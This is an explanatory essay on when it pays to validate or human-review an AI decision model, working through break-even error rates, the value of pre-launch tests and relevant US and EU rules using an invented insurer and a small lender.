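The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out when a factory should inspect the parts it buys. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below. Inspecting half of them is never the cheapest choice, because if the parts look alike and inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting the next does too.

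In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted almost $18 on every set. For a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 0.05% of transactions were wrong. The actual figure was 0.1%, so it was worth checking 1,000 transactions to find one mistake.

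For the invented insurer, the break-even error rate, at which reviewing a decision costs as much as the errors it prevents, is

15 / 300 = 5%.

Reviewing all 200,000 claims costs $3 million. The reviews prevent at most $2.4 million of errors if the model errs in 4% of claims, but could prevent $8.4 million if it errs in 14%.

The break-even rate also depends on the kind of claim, as the table shows using error costs from earlier examples.

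| Error | Cost | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage claim paid $50 short | $50 | 30% |
| Average wrong decision | $300 | 5% |
| Valid hospital bill refused | $2,600 | 0.6% |
| Medical evacuation decided wrongly | $20,000 | 0.075% |

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether a tool saves money depends on how the cost of checking its work compares with the cost of doing the work. A tool that copies fields from a form can pay for itself even if a person checks every field, because checking is quick. Where checking costs nearly as much as deciding, full review removes the benefit. Blind review is this expensive because the examiner has to make the whole decision. If the insurer showed examiners the model's answer, the cost might fall to $3 a claim, which would lower the break-even rate to 1%, but only if the examiners didn't start deferring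 to the model.

### What the rule leaves out

Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests each finished product before shipping it, so a bad part leads to a repair and never reaches a customer. Settled claims get no final test, so the insurer's $300 has to include harm to customers, which is harder to estimate than a repair bill.

The rule also assumes that inspectors find every bad part. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption and concludes that review pays only if

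chance of error > chance of error after review + cost of review / cost of an error.

If the insurer's examiners catch only three in four of the model's errors, the break-even rate rises from 5% to 5%/0.75, or about 6.7%. If they also overturn 2% of the model's correct decisions, as in the earlier example, it rises to 9.1%.

Even above that rate, full review may not be the best choice, because the insurer could instead leave the claims with its staff. The table shows the combined cost of handling, review and errors, relative to staff handling. It assumes that examiners catch 75% of errors and overturn 2% of correct decisions.

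| Model's error rate | Model alone | Model with every claim reviewed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.00 | $15.76 | $12.00 |
| 10% | $22.00 | $19.90 | $12.00 |
| 14% | $34.00 | $22.66 | $12.00 |

For these examiners, full review is never the cheapest option. It costs less to use a good model without review, or to have staff decide the claims themselves if the model is bad. Perfect examiners would change this, because full review would then cost $7 a claim whatever the model's error rate. An insurer that plans to review every claim should therefore measure its examiners' accuracy first.

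The all-or-none rule also fails when the insurer can tell which claims are riskier. In the earlier example, the model erred in 4% of all claims but in 30% of the 10,000 that looked suspicious. If the insurer applied the rule to the average error rate, it would review nothing. But reviewing only the suspicious claims would cost $150,000 and, even with the imperfect examiners, leave the insurer and its customers about $483,000 a year better off. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to rank cases by the expected saving from review and review them in order until the saving reaches zero.

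Finally, the rule requires a known and steady error rate. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. For the insurer, 300 spot checks a month would cost $54,000 a year, less than 2% of the price of full review.

According to Baudin (2017), Deming considered acceptance sampling a waste of money and blamed it for guaranteeing that some customers would get defective products. This criticism is strong when a factory already knows that its supplier's defect rate is steady, because a sample from one delivery then reveals nothing about the parts left in the box. It is weaker for an insurer considering a new model, because the insurer needs a sample to find out the error rate.

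### Reviewing documents for privilege

Lawyers face a similar choice when they hand over documents in a lawsuit. They may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice to a client, and traditionally a person reads every document to find them. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, proposes a way to decide which documents a person should read when software can also classify them.

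The software can make two kinds of mistake: disclosing a privileged document or withholding an ordinary one. For each document, the lawyers multiply the chance of each mistake by its cost and add the results to get the document's expected cost. They read the documents with the highest expected cost first and stop when it falls below the cost of reading a document, which the paper puts at $5. To estimate the chances, they check a few of the software's high-, medium- and low-confidence decisions and see how often each kind is wrong.

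The lawyers estimate the costs using their own judgment. For instance, if disclosing a privileged document has a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, each such mistake costs $2,000 on average.

Depending on the stakes, the lawyers should read all, none or part of the collection. In one of the paper's examples, a disadvantageous settlement would cost $125,000 and there are 10,000 privileged documents. Under the paper's assumptions, either mistake then costs $62.50. Even with a 5% chance of each mistake, the lowest the example allows, the expected cost is $6.25 a document, so the lawyers should read every document. With $3,000 at stake and 5,000 privileged documents, the expected cost stays below $5 a document even if both mistakes are very likely, so they should read none.

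The calculation in the paper's opening illustration goes wrong because it treats all 50,000 documents in a collection as privileged. It compares people who find 99% of privileged documents with software that finds 80%, and concludes that software alone would disclose 9,500 more, which would probably justify spending $250,000 on human review. If only 500 documents were privileged, as in another of the paper's examples, the software would disclose just 95 more. At $2,000 each, those mistakes would cost $190,000, which is less than the price of human review.

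An insurer could make the same mistake by applying an error rate for refusals to all its claims.

### What a test before launch is worth

Whether to run a test depends on its value of information, which is how much the test improves the launch decision on average. Suppose the invented insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model errs in 4% of claims, the same rate as its staff, and a 20% chance that it errs in 14%. Full review does worse than the staff in the table above, so the insurer will either let the model work alone or keep its staff.

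The good model gains $8 a claim. The bad one makes ten more wrong decisions per 100 claims, which costs $30 a claim and turns the $8 saving into a $22 loss. Launching without a test therefore gains, on average,

0.8 × $8 − 0.2 × $22 = $2 a claim.

If the insurer knew which model it had, it would launch only the good one and gain an average of 0.8 × $8 = $6.40 a claim. The difference, $4.40 a claim, is the value of perfect information. No test can be worth more than this, because a test can at best reveal the error rate exactly. The limit is $880,000 for 200,000 claims, $8,800 for 2,000 claims and $2,200 for 500.

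A real test is worth less than a perfect one because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. With 200 reviews by the imperfect examiners and a limit of 16 reported errors, the good model would fail about 2% of the time and the bad one would pass about 4% of the time. These mistakes reduce the test's value to about $4.10 a claim. With 1,000 reviews, mistakes would be so rare that the test would be worth almost the full $4.40. With 50 reviews and a limit of four errors, it would be worth about $2.66. The table shows what remains after the insurer pays for the reviews.

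| Reviews | Cost | 200,000 claims | 2,000 claims | 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $750 | $531,000 | $4,600 | $600 |
| 200 | $3,000 | $817,000 | $5,200 | −$900 |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $865,000 | −$6,200 | −$12,800 |

The large insurer should buy 1,000 reviews, and an insurer with 2,000 claims should buy about 200. For an insurer with only 500 claims, 200 reviews cost more than they are worth, but a rough test with 50 is still worth the cost.

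Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses the same ceiling to reject a proposed pilot. A hypothetical company wants to spend $200,000 on a live trial of a system that issues refunds on its own. Perfect information about whether to expand the system would be worth at most $88,629, so the company can reject the trial without working out how accurate the trial would be. Srivastava instead recommends a $15,000 period of silent running to learn the error rate.

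A test isn't necessarily worth running just because it costs less than perfect information would be worth. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016), a review of medical research, calls this condition necessary but not sufficient. In another of Srivastava's examples, perfect information would be worth about $1.14 million, but a test with 59 planted errors would be worth only about $365,000.

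A test is also worthless if no result would change what the company does. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that if a company can't repair a system already in use, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluating the system only adds cost. The same would be true for the insurer if its board had already promised to launch the model whatever the examiners found.

### Why volume matters

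A test costs about the same for a large insurer as for a small one, but its benefit grows with the number of claims the model later decides. On the invented figures, 200 reviews are worth their cost once the model will decide about 730 claims, and 1,000 reviews once it will decide about 3,400. Increasing the sample from 200 reviews to 1,000 is worthwhile only above about 40,000 claims, because the first 200 provide most of the information.

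Tests also have fixed costs, such as writing instructions and training examiners. Zhang and Esposito treat the cost of an evaluation as a fixed amount plus an amount per case. If preparation cost $5,000, the insurer would need about 1,950 claims for the 200-review test to pay for itself.

The relevant volume is the number of claims the model will decide while the evidence remains useful, which may be less than a year's worth. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI system that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored. They estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether the system had changed by as much as it did around its largest update. The estimate has a range of one to 21 weeks and depends on a few sudden changes. If the insurer's evidence also lasted five weeks, it would cover only about 19,000 claims,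 and the ceiling on the test's value would fall from $880,000 to about $85,000. That would still cover the cost of 1,000 reviews, but the insurer would have to keep buying new ones.

Delay can cost much more than the reviews. If the insurer spends a month on silent running before it launches the model, it gives up an average gain of $6.40 on each of about 16,700 claims. The total, $107,000, is seven times the price of 1,000 reviews. Replaying closed claims avoids most of the delay, so a large insurer may do better to start with replay and use silent running only for questions it can't answer from old files.

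If a company reviews every decision and loses money on each one, higher volume increases the loss. Srivastava describes a hypothetical refund system that saves $4 a case, but the company keeps only $2 of that when a person must approve each refund. The approval costs $1.80 and the remaining errors cost 30 cents per refund, so the company loses 10 cents on every refund, or $21,900 a year at 600 refunds a day.

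### When customers bear the errors

The calculations so far include everyone's losses, but the insurer pays for the reviews and its customers bear much of the cost of errors. Suppose, as before, that a wrong decision costs customers $200 and the insurer $100. The table repeats the calculations using only the insurer's $100.

| | All losses | Insurer's losses only |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate with perfect examiners | 5% | 15% |
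| Gain from launching the bad model, per claim | −$22 | −$2 |
| Value of perfect information, per claim | $4.40 | $0.40 |
| Ceiling on a test's value, 200,000 claims | $880,000 | $80,000 |
| Ceiling on a test's value, 2,000 claims | $8,800 | $800 |

The bad model costs the insurer so little that detecting it is worth only an eleventh as much. The large insurer would still have good reason to buy a test. The insurer with 2,000 claims wouldn't spend $3,000 on 200 reviews, even though the reviews would leave it and its customers $5,200 better off in total. If the insurer bore less than $80 of each error, it would profit from launching even the bad model, so the test would be worth nothing to it.

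In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem across the economy. In their model, automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, but checking the results depends on scarce human time and experience. Checking is especially expensive when mistakes take years to appear, because whoever approves the work remains responsible in the meantime. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and companies may automate them anyway.

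In the model, each company chooses a verification budget that balances the cost of checking against the harm it expects to pay for. The best budget rises with the company's liability and the number of AI agents it uses, and falls when the agents are more reliable to begin with. If companies pay for none of the harm, they cut checking to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability or compulsory insurance, which would make companies take into account more of the harm they cause. If the invented insurer had to compensate customers in full, its calculation would match the first column of the table.

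The argument about liability seems right, and the insurer's figures illustrate it. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical and doesn't measure how much checking companies do. Its claim that human checking can't keep pace with automation applies better to correcting individual errors than to measuring an error rate. Catalini and colleagues accept that companies will have to sample, but treat the falling share of checked work as a growing danger. That share hardly affects how precisely a sample measures an error rate, as explained earlier, though the danger is real for rare, severe errors.

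The reviewer's incentives may also differ from the institution's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how carefully to check an AI system's output, and it measures the worker's benefit separately from the institution's. Obvious errors take little effort to find, while deeper checks may require the worker to redo the calculation or consult an expert. The insurer might want examiners to spend 15 minutes on each claim, but an examiner whose pay depends on the number of files closed has a reason to stop after five minutes.

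### Harms that resist pricing

Putting a price on an error may seem wrong when the error could kill someone, but the insurer can sometimes avoid choosing one by working out how low it would have to be for review not to be worthwhile. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's evacuation decisions would lead to a death, and examiners would catch three in four of those decisions. Reviewing all 200 evacuation claims each year would cost $3,000 and prevent 0.15 deaths on average, or about $20,000 per death prevented. Few people would think that too much to pay, so the insurer can decide to review these claims without settling what a life is worth.

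This works only when the costs clearly outweigh the benefits, or the reverse. If preventing a death cost $20 million, the insurer would have to decide whether that was worth paying, a judgment it could otherwise have avoided.

Another approach is to set a limit on expected harm that no financial gain can override. Srivastava applies such a limit to a hypothetical refund system, allowing at most $300,000 a year in expected losses from unsafe refunds. The most profitable design, which uses automated checks, has a net value of about $2.01 million a year, but its expected losses of $333,000 exceed the limit. Reducing the volume from 1,644 to 1,400 cases a day lowers the losses to about $284,000, which is within the limit.

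However, with a limit, the company in this example gives up about $298,000 a year in net value to reduce expected losses by $49,000. That could be reasonable if the losses fall on people who get none of the benefit, but the company should know it is making this trade. A limit on total losses also doesn't account for who bears them. Losses of $284,000 spread over thousands of small refunds are easier to accept than the same amount taken from a few families who can't pay a hospital bill.

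### Guesses in the calculation

The insurer has no firm evidence for its estimate of a 20% chance that the model is bad. It can repeat the calculation with other estimates to see whether this matters.

| Chance that the model is bad | Ceiling per claim | 200,000 claims | 2,000 claims | 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.22 | $44,000 | $440 | $110 |
| 5% | $1.10 | $220,000 | $2,200 | $550 |
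| 20% | $4.40 | $880,000 | $8,800 | $2,200 |
| 26.7% | $5.87 | $1,173,000 | $11,700 | $2,900 |
| 50% | $4.00 | $800,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $0.80 | $160,000 | $1,600 | $400 |

Information is worth most when the insurer puts the chance of a bad model at 26.7%, where launching the model and keeping the staff have the same average result. It is worth less when the insurer is already fairly sure what to do. For every guess in the table, the ceiling is well above $3,000 with 200,000 claims and below $3,000 with 500. The guess matters most for the insurer with 2,000 claims, which should consider the 200-review test only if its guess is between about 7% and 81%.

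The insurer also has to guess a bad model's error rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 14%, the insurer would still gain $2 a claim by using the model. It would launch the model whether it was good or bad, so a test would be worth nothing unless the insurer had promised customers that the model would be no worse than its staff.

A more serious weakness is that the $880,000 ceiling applies only if the insurer would otherwise run a bad model for a whole year without noticing. With 300 spot checks a month, it would almost certainly notice a 14% error rate after the first month. A test before launch would then prevent only one month of losses, worth about $73,000 on average. That saving still easily covers replaying 1,000 claims. But it is less than the $107,000 in delay costs from a month of silent running, so launching with spot checks looks cheaper than silent running.

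The comparison leaves out who takes the risk. If the model were bad, it would make about 1,700 more wrong decisions in its first month than the staff would have, and customers would bear most of the harm. An insurer that launches first to save money is experimenting on people who haven't agreed to it. Replay is better here because it can reveal a model this bad without a month's delay and without exposing customers to its mistakes.

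Oard and colleagues suggest reviewing somewhat more than the calculated amount to allow for surprises. They call this an "administrator's discount", after a story about James Webb, the head of NASA. His engineers estimated that the Apollo programme would cost $8 billion to $12 billion, but Webb told President Kennedy $20 billion because he knew that early estimates are often too low. The same caution suits a company that would regret too little review more than too much. For the insurer with 2,000 claims, it is a reason to review 200 claims rather than 50, although the expected benefit differs by only about $600. It doesn't justify reviewing every claim, which would cost the insurer $30,000.

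## What to do when validation is too expensive

A company that can't afford to validate a model can give the model less to decide, rely partly on other people's tests, or have its staff keep making the decisions. It should first check which of these options the law allows. Some laws require a company to test its system, and reviewing a sample of decisions can help meet that requirement. Others require a person to decide or reconsider individual cases, and reviewing a sample doesn't satisfy them.

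### What the law requires

Some of the strictest rules in the United States concern health insurance. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any claim or request for advance approval before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law, now in effect, as stopping insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. An earlier version would have banned AI denials outright, but the final text never mentions AI, so the director's duty also applies when a junior employee proposes the denial. The act doesn't restrict approvals. It also sets no minimum review time, which may make it hard to enforce against hurried sign-offs.

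The act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) requires health plans to review their software's performance periodically and revise it to improve accuracy. The act prescribes no method, but reviewing a sample of decisions seems reasonable. Even if a sample showed that the software made fewer mistakes than doctors, it still could not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Automatic approvals are probably lawful, because the provision that lets only qualified professionals make "a determination of medical necessity" refers back to a clause that reserves only denials and modifications for them.

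In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate them if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The company therefore needs someone available who can change the result, though not a person for every case. If 5% of the 20,000 customers the invented insurer refuses each year asked for a human review, the reviews would cost $15,000 a year.

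The European Commission proposed changing Article 22, but an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. Member states have since agreed on a negotiating position, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies in the meantime.

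The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives borrowers a more specific right. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the borrower can get an explanation, respond to it, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. The rules apply from November 20, 2026 and now cover loans below €200, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). However, the directive depends on national laws, and Portugal missed the 2025 deadline for passing one. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo*, an opinion article, points out that borrowers can't invoke the directive itself against a private lender. They can still use the GDPR, which applies directly.

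The EU's AI Act will also require providers to test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, much like the acceptance criteria described earlier. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. A sample could support the required testing, but it can't provide the human oversight that the act will also require for high-risk systems.

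The US bank guidance deals with testing and doesn't require a person to decide each case. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets either a bank's own staff or outsiders validate a vendor's model. The OCC has told community banks they don't have to validate their models every year. Although the guidance isn't binding, regulators can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices.

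The UK conduct regulator has no AI-specific rules for insurers, but insurers' general duties to customers apply equally to automated decisions, according to the law firm TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026). TLT warns that the number of decisions needing expert review can outgrow a company's capacity. This is a serious problem where the law requires someone to review every case, but much less so where a sample is enough, because the sample hardly needs to grow with the number of decisions.

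### Giving the model less to decide

With 200,000 claims a year, the invented insurer can easily afford a test. An insurer with only 500 claims a year would pay $3,000 for 200 reviews, while a good model would save it $4,000 a year. Suppose, as before, that there is an 80% chance that the model is good and errs in 4% of claims, like the staff, and a 20% chance that it is bad and errs in 14%. Launching it untested would gain $4,000 a year if it is good and lose $11,000 if it is bad, for an average gain of $1,000 a year.

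The insurer could let the model approve claims but have staff decide any claim it would refuse. Suppose the good model would refuse 10% of claims, with errors in 22% of its refusals and 2% of its approvals. If staff get their usual 4% wrong, the insurer gives up $400 of its handling savings but avoids nine errors that would have cost $2,700. Its yearly gain rises to $6,300. If the model is bad because it would wrongly refuse another 50 claims a year, the insurer still gains $5,300, because staff correct most of those errors.

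This arrangement does not catch wrong approvals. A model that approved everything would never send staff a claim. In this example, the insurer would then pay 48 invalid claims a year, and it and its customers would be $4,400 worse off than if staff decided. Staff may also defer to the model if they know they only receive claims it would refuse, so the insurer should mix in some claims that the model would have approved.

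A cap on the claim amount limits the damage from both kinds of error. As shown earlier, even the bad model is worth using when an error costs less than $80. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 500 claims are for less than $200, and an error on one of these costs $50. Using the model on these claims would then gain the insurer $1,600 a year if the model is good and $600 if it is bad. The insurer could skip the test, because neither result would change its decision. The average gain of $1,400 is also higher than the gain from launching the model on every claim. But some customers can't easily afford to lose $50, and customers may file more small claims once they learn that the insurer pays them readily, so the insurer also needs a limit per customer.

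Errors also cost less if the insurer can reverse them quickly. Suppose an error costs $30 if the insurer corrects it within days and $300 otherwise. To bring the average down to $80, the insurer would have to correct about 81% of its errors within days. It can't rely on appeals for this, because few customers make them and nobody contests a wrong approval. Lenders may also be unable to reverse wrong approvals. Under the European Union directive, a lender can't use its own poor assessment of a borrower as grounds for canceling the loan, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

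Decisions are safer when they expire automatically. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. If it were limited to 30 days, a mistaken renewal would come up for another check sooner, but patients would have to renew more often.

The insurer could also send uncertain claims to staff, which is worthwhile when the model's chance of error on a claim is above the 6.7% limit calculated earlier. In the earlier example, 5% of claims looked suspicious and the model got 30% of those wrong. Staff would handle 25 claims a year, at a cost of $200 in lost savings, and prevent between six and seven errors worth about $1,950. But without a test, the insurer doesn't know whether the claims it finds suspicious are the ones the model gets wrong. Running the model twice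 and sending disagreements to staff would catch inconsistent answers, but not errors the model repeats because it misreads a rule every time.

### Using a model simple enough to inspect

Another way to avoid an expensive test is to use a model whose rules people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that companies and governments should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She argued that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can misrepresent how it reaches its decisions, which people can see directly in an interpretable model. Rudin found that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones for data in neat columns with meaningful labels, although many people assume otherwise. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant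 will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

The same year, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine. He argued that doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that the drugs helped. This is a good reply for a company that can run the equivalent of a trial, but it doesn't help one that can't afford to. Experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a more troubling result. People used models to estimate apartment prices, and those who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

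Readable rules can also be bad, as they were in Michigan's fraud software. Inspecting them helps only if the inspector is competent and has the authority to change them.

The insurer's main difficulty is that claims arrive as letters, receipts and scanned certificates, which a short list of rules can't read. The insurer could use an opaque model to extract the dates and amounts, and written rules to make the decision. A clerk can check an extracted date in about a minute, so 200 checks would cost around $200 instead of $3,000. If the rules could settle half of the 500 claims and staff decided the rest, the insurer would save $2,000 a year in handling, less the cost of writing and inspecting the rules.

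### Sharing one validation

Small companies that use the same product could share the cost of one validation. If 40 small insurers split the $11,700 cost of 780 reviews, each would pay about $290. The vendor could organise this, but the insurers should choose the claims and the examiners, since the vendor gains if its product passes.

If the sample contained about 20 claims from each insurer, a 4% error rate overall could hide a 30% error rate at an insurer with unusual policy wording. Each insurer therefore needs its own check. The insurer could review 30 decisions, at a cost of $450, and reject the model if four or more were wrong. This check would reject a model with a 30% error rate about 99% of the time, one with a 14% rate 62% of the time, and one with a 4% rate only 3% of the time.

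Together, the shared test and the local check would cost about $740, a quarter of the price of 200 reviews. The insurers would still have to repeat the local check when they changed their policies, and the whole test when the vendor changed the model. They would also share any mistake the examiners missed. The Federal Reserve guidance similarly calls for evaluating a bank's customisation of a vendor's model during validation.

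### Keeping people in charge

The insurer could keep its staff. With 500 claims, it would give up at most $4,000 a year in savings and avoid the risk of losing $11,000. Customers would still suffer about 20 staff errors a year and whatever delays they face now.

Keeping staff also allows a cheaper test. The insurer can run the model on last year's 500 closed claims and have examiners review only those where the model and the staff disagree. If the model and the staff each err in 4% of claims independently, they will disagree on about 38 claims, which will cost roughly $600 to review. If the model errs in 14%, they will disagree on about 84, which will cost roughly $1,300, and the examiners will usually side with the staff. This test can distinguish a 4% error rate from a 14% one with much more confidence than 50 random reviews could. Despite the limits of replay and of reviewing only disagreements,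 an insurer of this size should probably try it before deciding that validation is unaffordable.

### The harm done by waiting

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk." In a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare, they say 125,000 people die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, and patients go without medication when they can't get a timely renewal. They accept that AI will make mistakes, and ask whether it is safer than the current system.

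Someone could use this as an argument for deploying a model without validation:

1. The present system harms people through delay and error.
2. The model would cause less harm.
3. Validation takes time, during which the present harm continues.

If this argument is right, a company should deploy the model now. The argument deserves a serious answer because testing too slowly can harm people who never appear in the company's error statistics.

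The first premise is true, but the 125,000 figure overstates what faster renewals could achieve. People also stop taking medicine because they forget, can't afford it or dislike the side effects, and a renewal system does little about those problems. The third premise is weaker than it looks because a company can replay old cases in days.

The second premise matters most, because without some evidence of the model's error rate, nobody can know whether it would cause less harm. Suppose faster decisions were worth $10 a claim to the invented insurer's customers. Together with the $8 saved on handling, that would justify an error rate of up to 10%, six percentage points above the staff's 4%. The insurer would still need to know whether its model erred in, say, 8% of claims, and so was worth using, or in 14%, and so was not.

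The argument can succeed without a precise error rate if the delay is harmful enough. If faster decisions were worth more than $22 a claim, even the model with a 14% error rate would be an improvement. A faster decision might be worth that much to a patient who is about to run out of an essential drug and can't see a doctor for weeks. But the company would still need a reason to think that the model's error rate was no higher than 14%. It would also have to consider other ways of reducing delay, such as hiring temporary staff or letting pharmacists extend prescriptions for a few days.

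Pavelle and Oskowitz are best understood as arguing for starting a supervised trial soon, without demanding that the model be perfect. They don't argue for skipping validation. They say Doctronic will earn full autonomy by proving that it should have it, and when they wrote, physicians were still checking every renewal.

### A small lender with a purchased score

Suppose a lender receives 300 applications a year and approves 200, and ten of those loans default. It wants to buy an opaque credit score and use it to decide which applications to approve. It can't learn much from its own defaults, because ten in 200 is compatible with a true default rate anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. Like any lender, it also has no repayment record for the applicants it refused.

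Several of the cheaper options suit this lender badly. Using the score to approve loans but not to refuse them would leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay, and in the EU the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The lender also can't assume that a vendor's score is only advice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The lender would need an employee who could explain the assessment and change the result, and it would depend on the vendor for the explanation.

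Pooling records with similar lenders is more promising. Twenty lenders together would have about 4,000 loans and 200 defaults a year, enough to estimate the default rate to within about 0.7 percentage points and to check whether low scores go with more defaults. They would still know little about refused applicants, unless some lenders had approved people others would have refused.

The lender should keep its loan officer until it has such evidence. At the insurer's $8 per case, automation would save the lender only $2,400 a year, and one bad $5,000 loan could cancel two years of savings. The lender's low volume makes validation expensive, but it also keeps the cost of the officer low. The score may be more accurate than the officer, so the lender shouldn't ignore it. The officer could record a decision on each application before seeing the score, then review the applications where the two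 disagree. This would take little extra time, and the lender could add the records to the shared pool.
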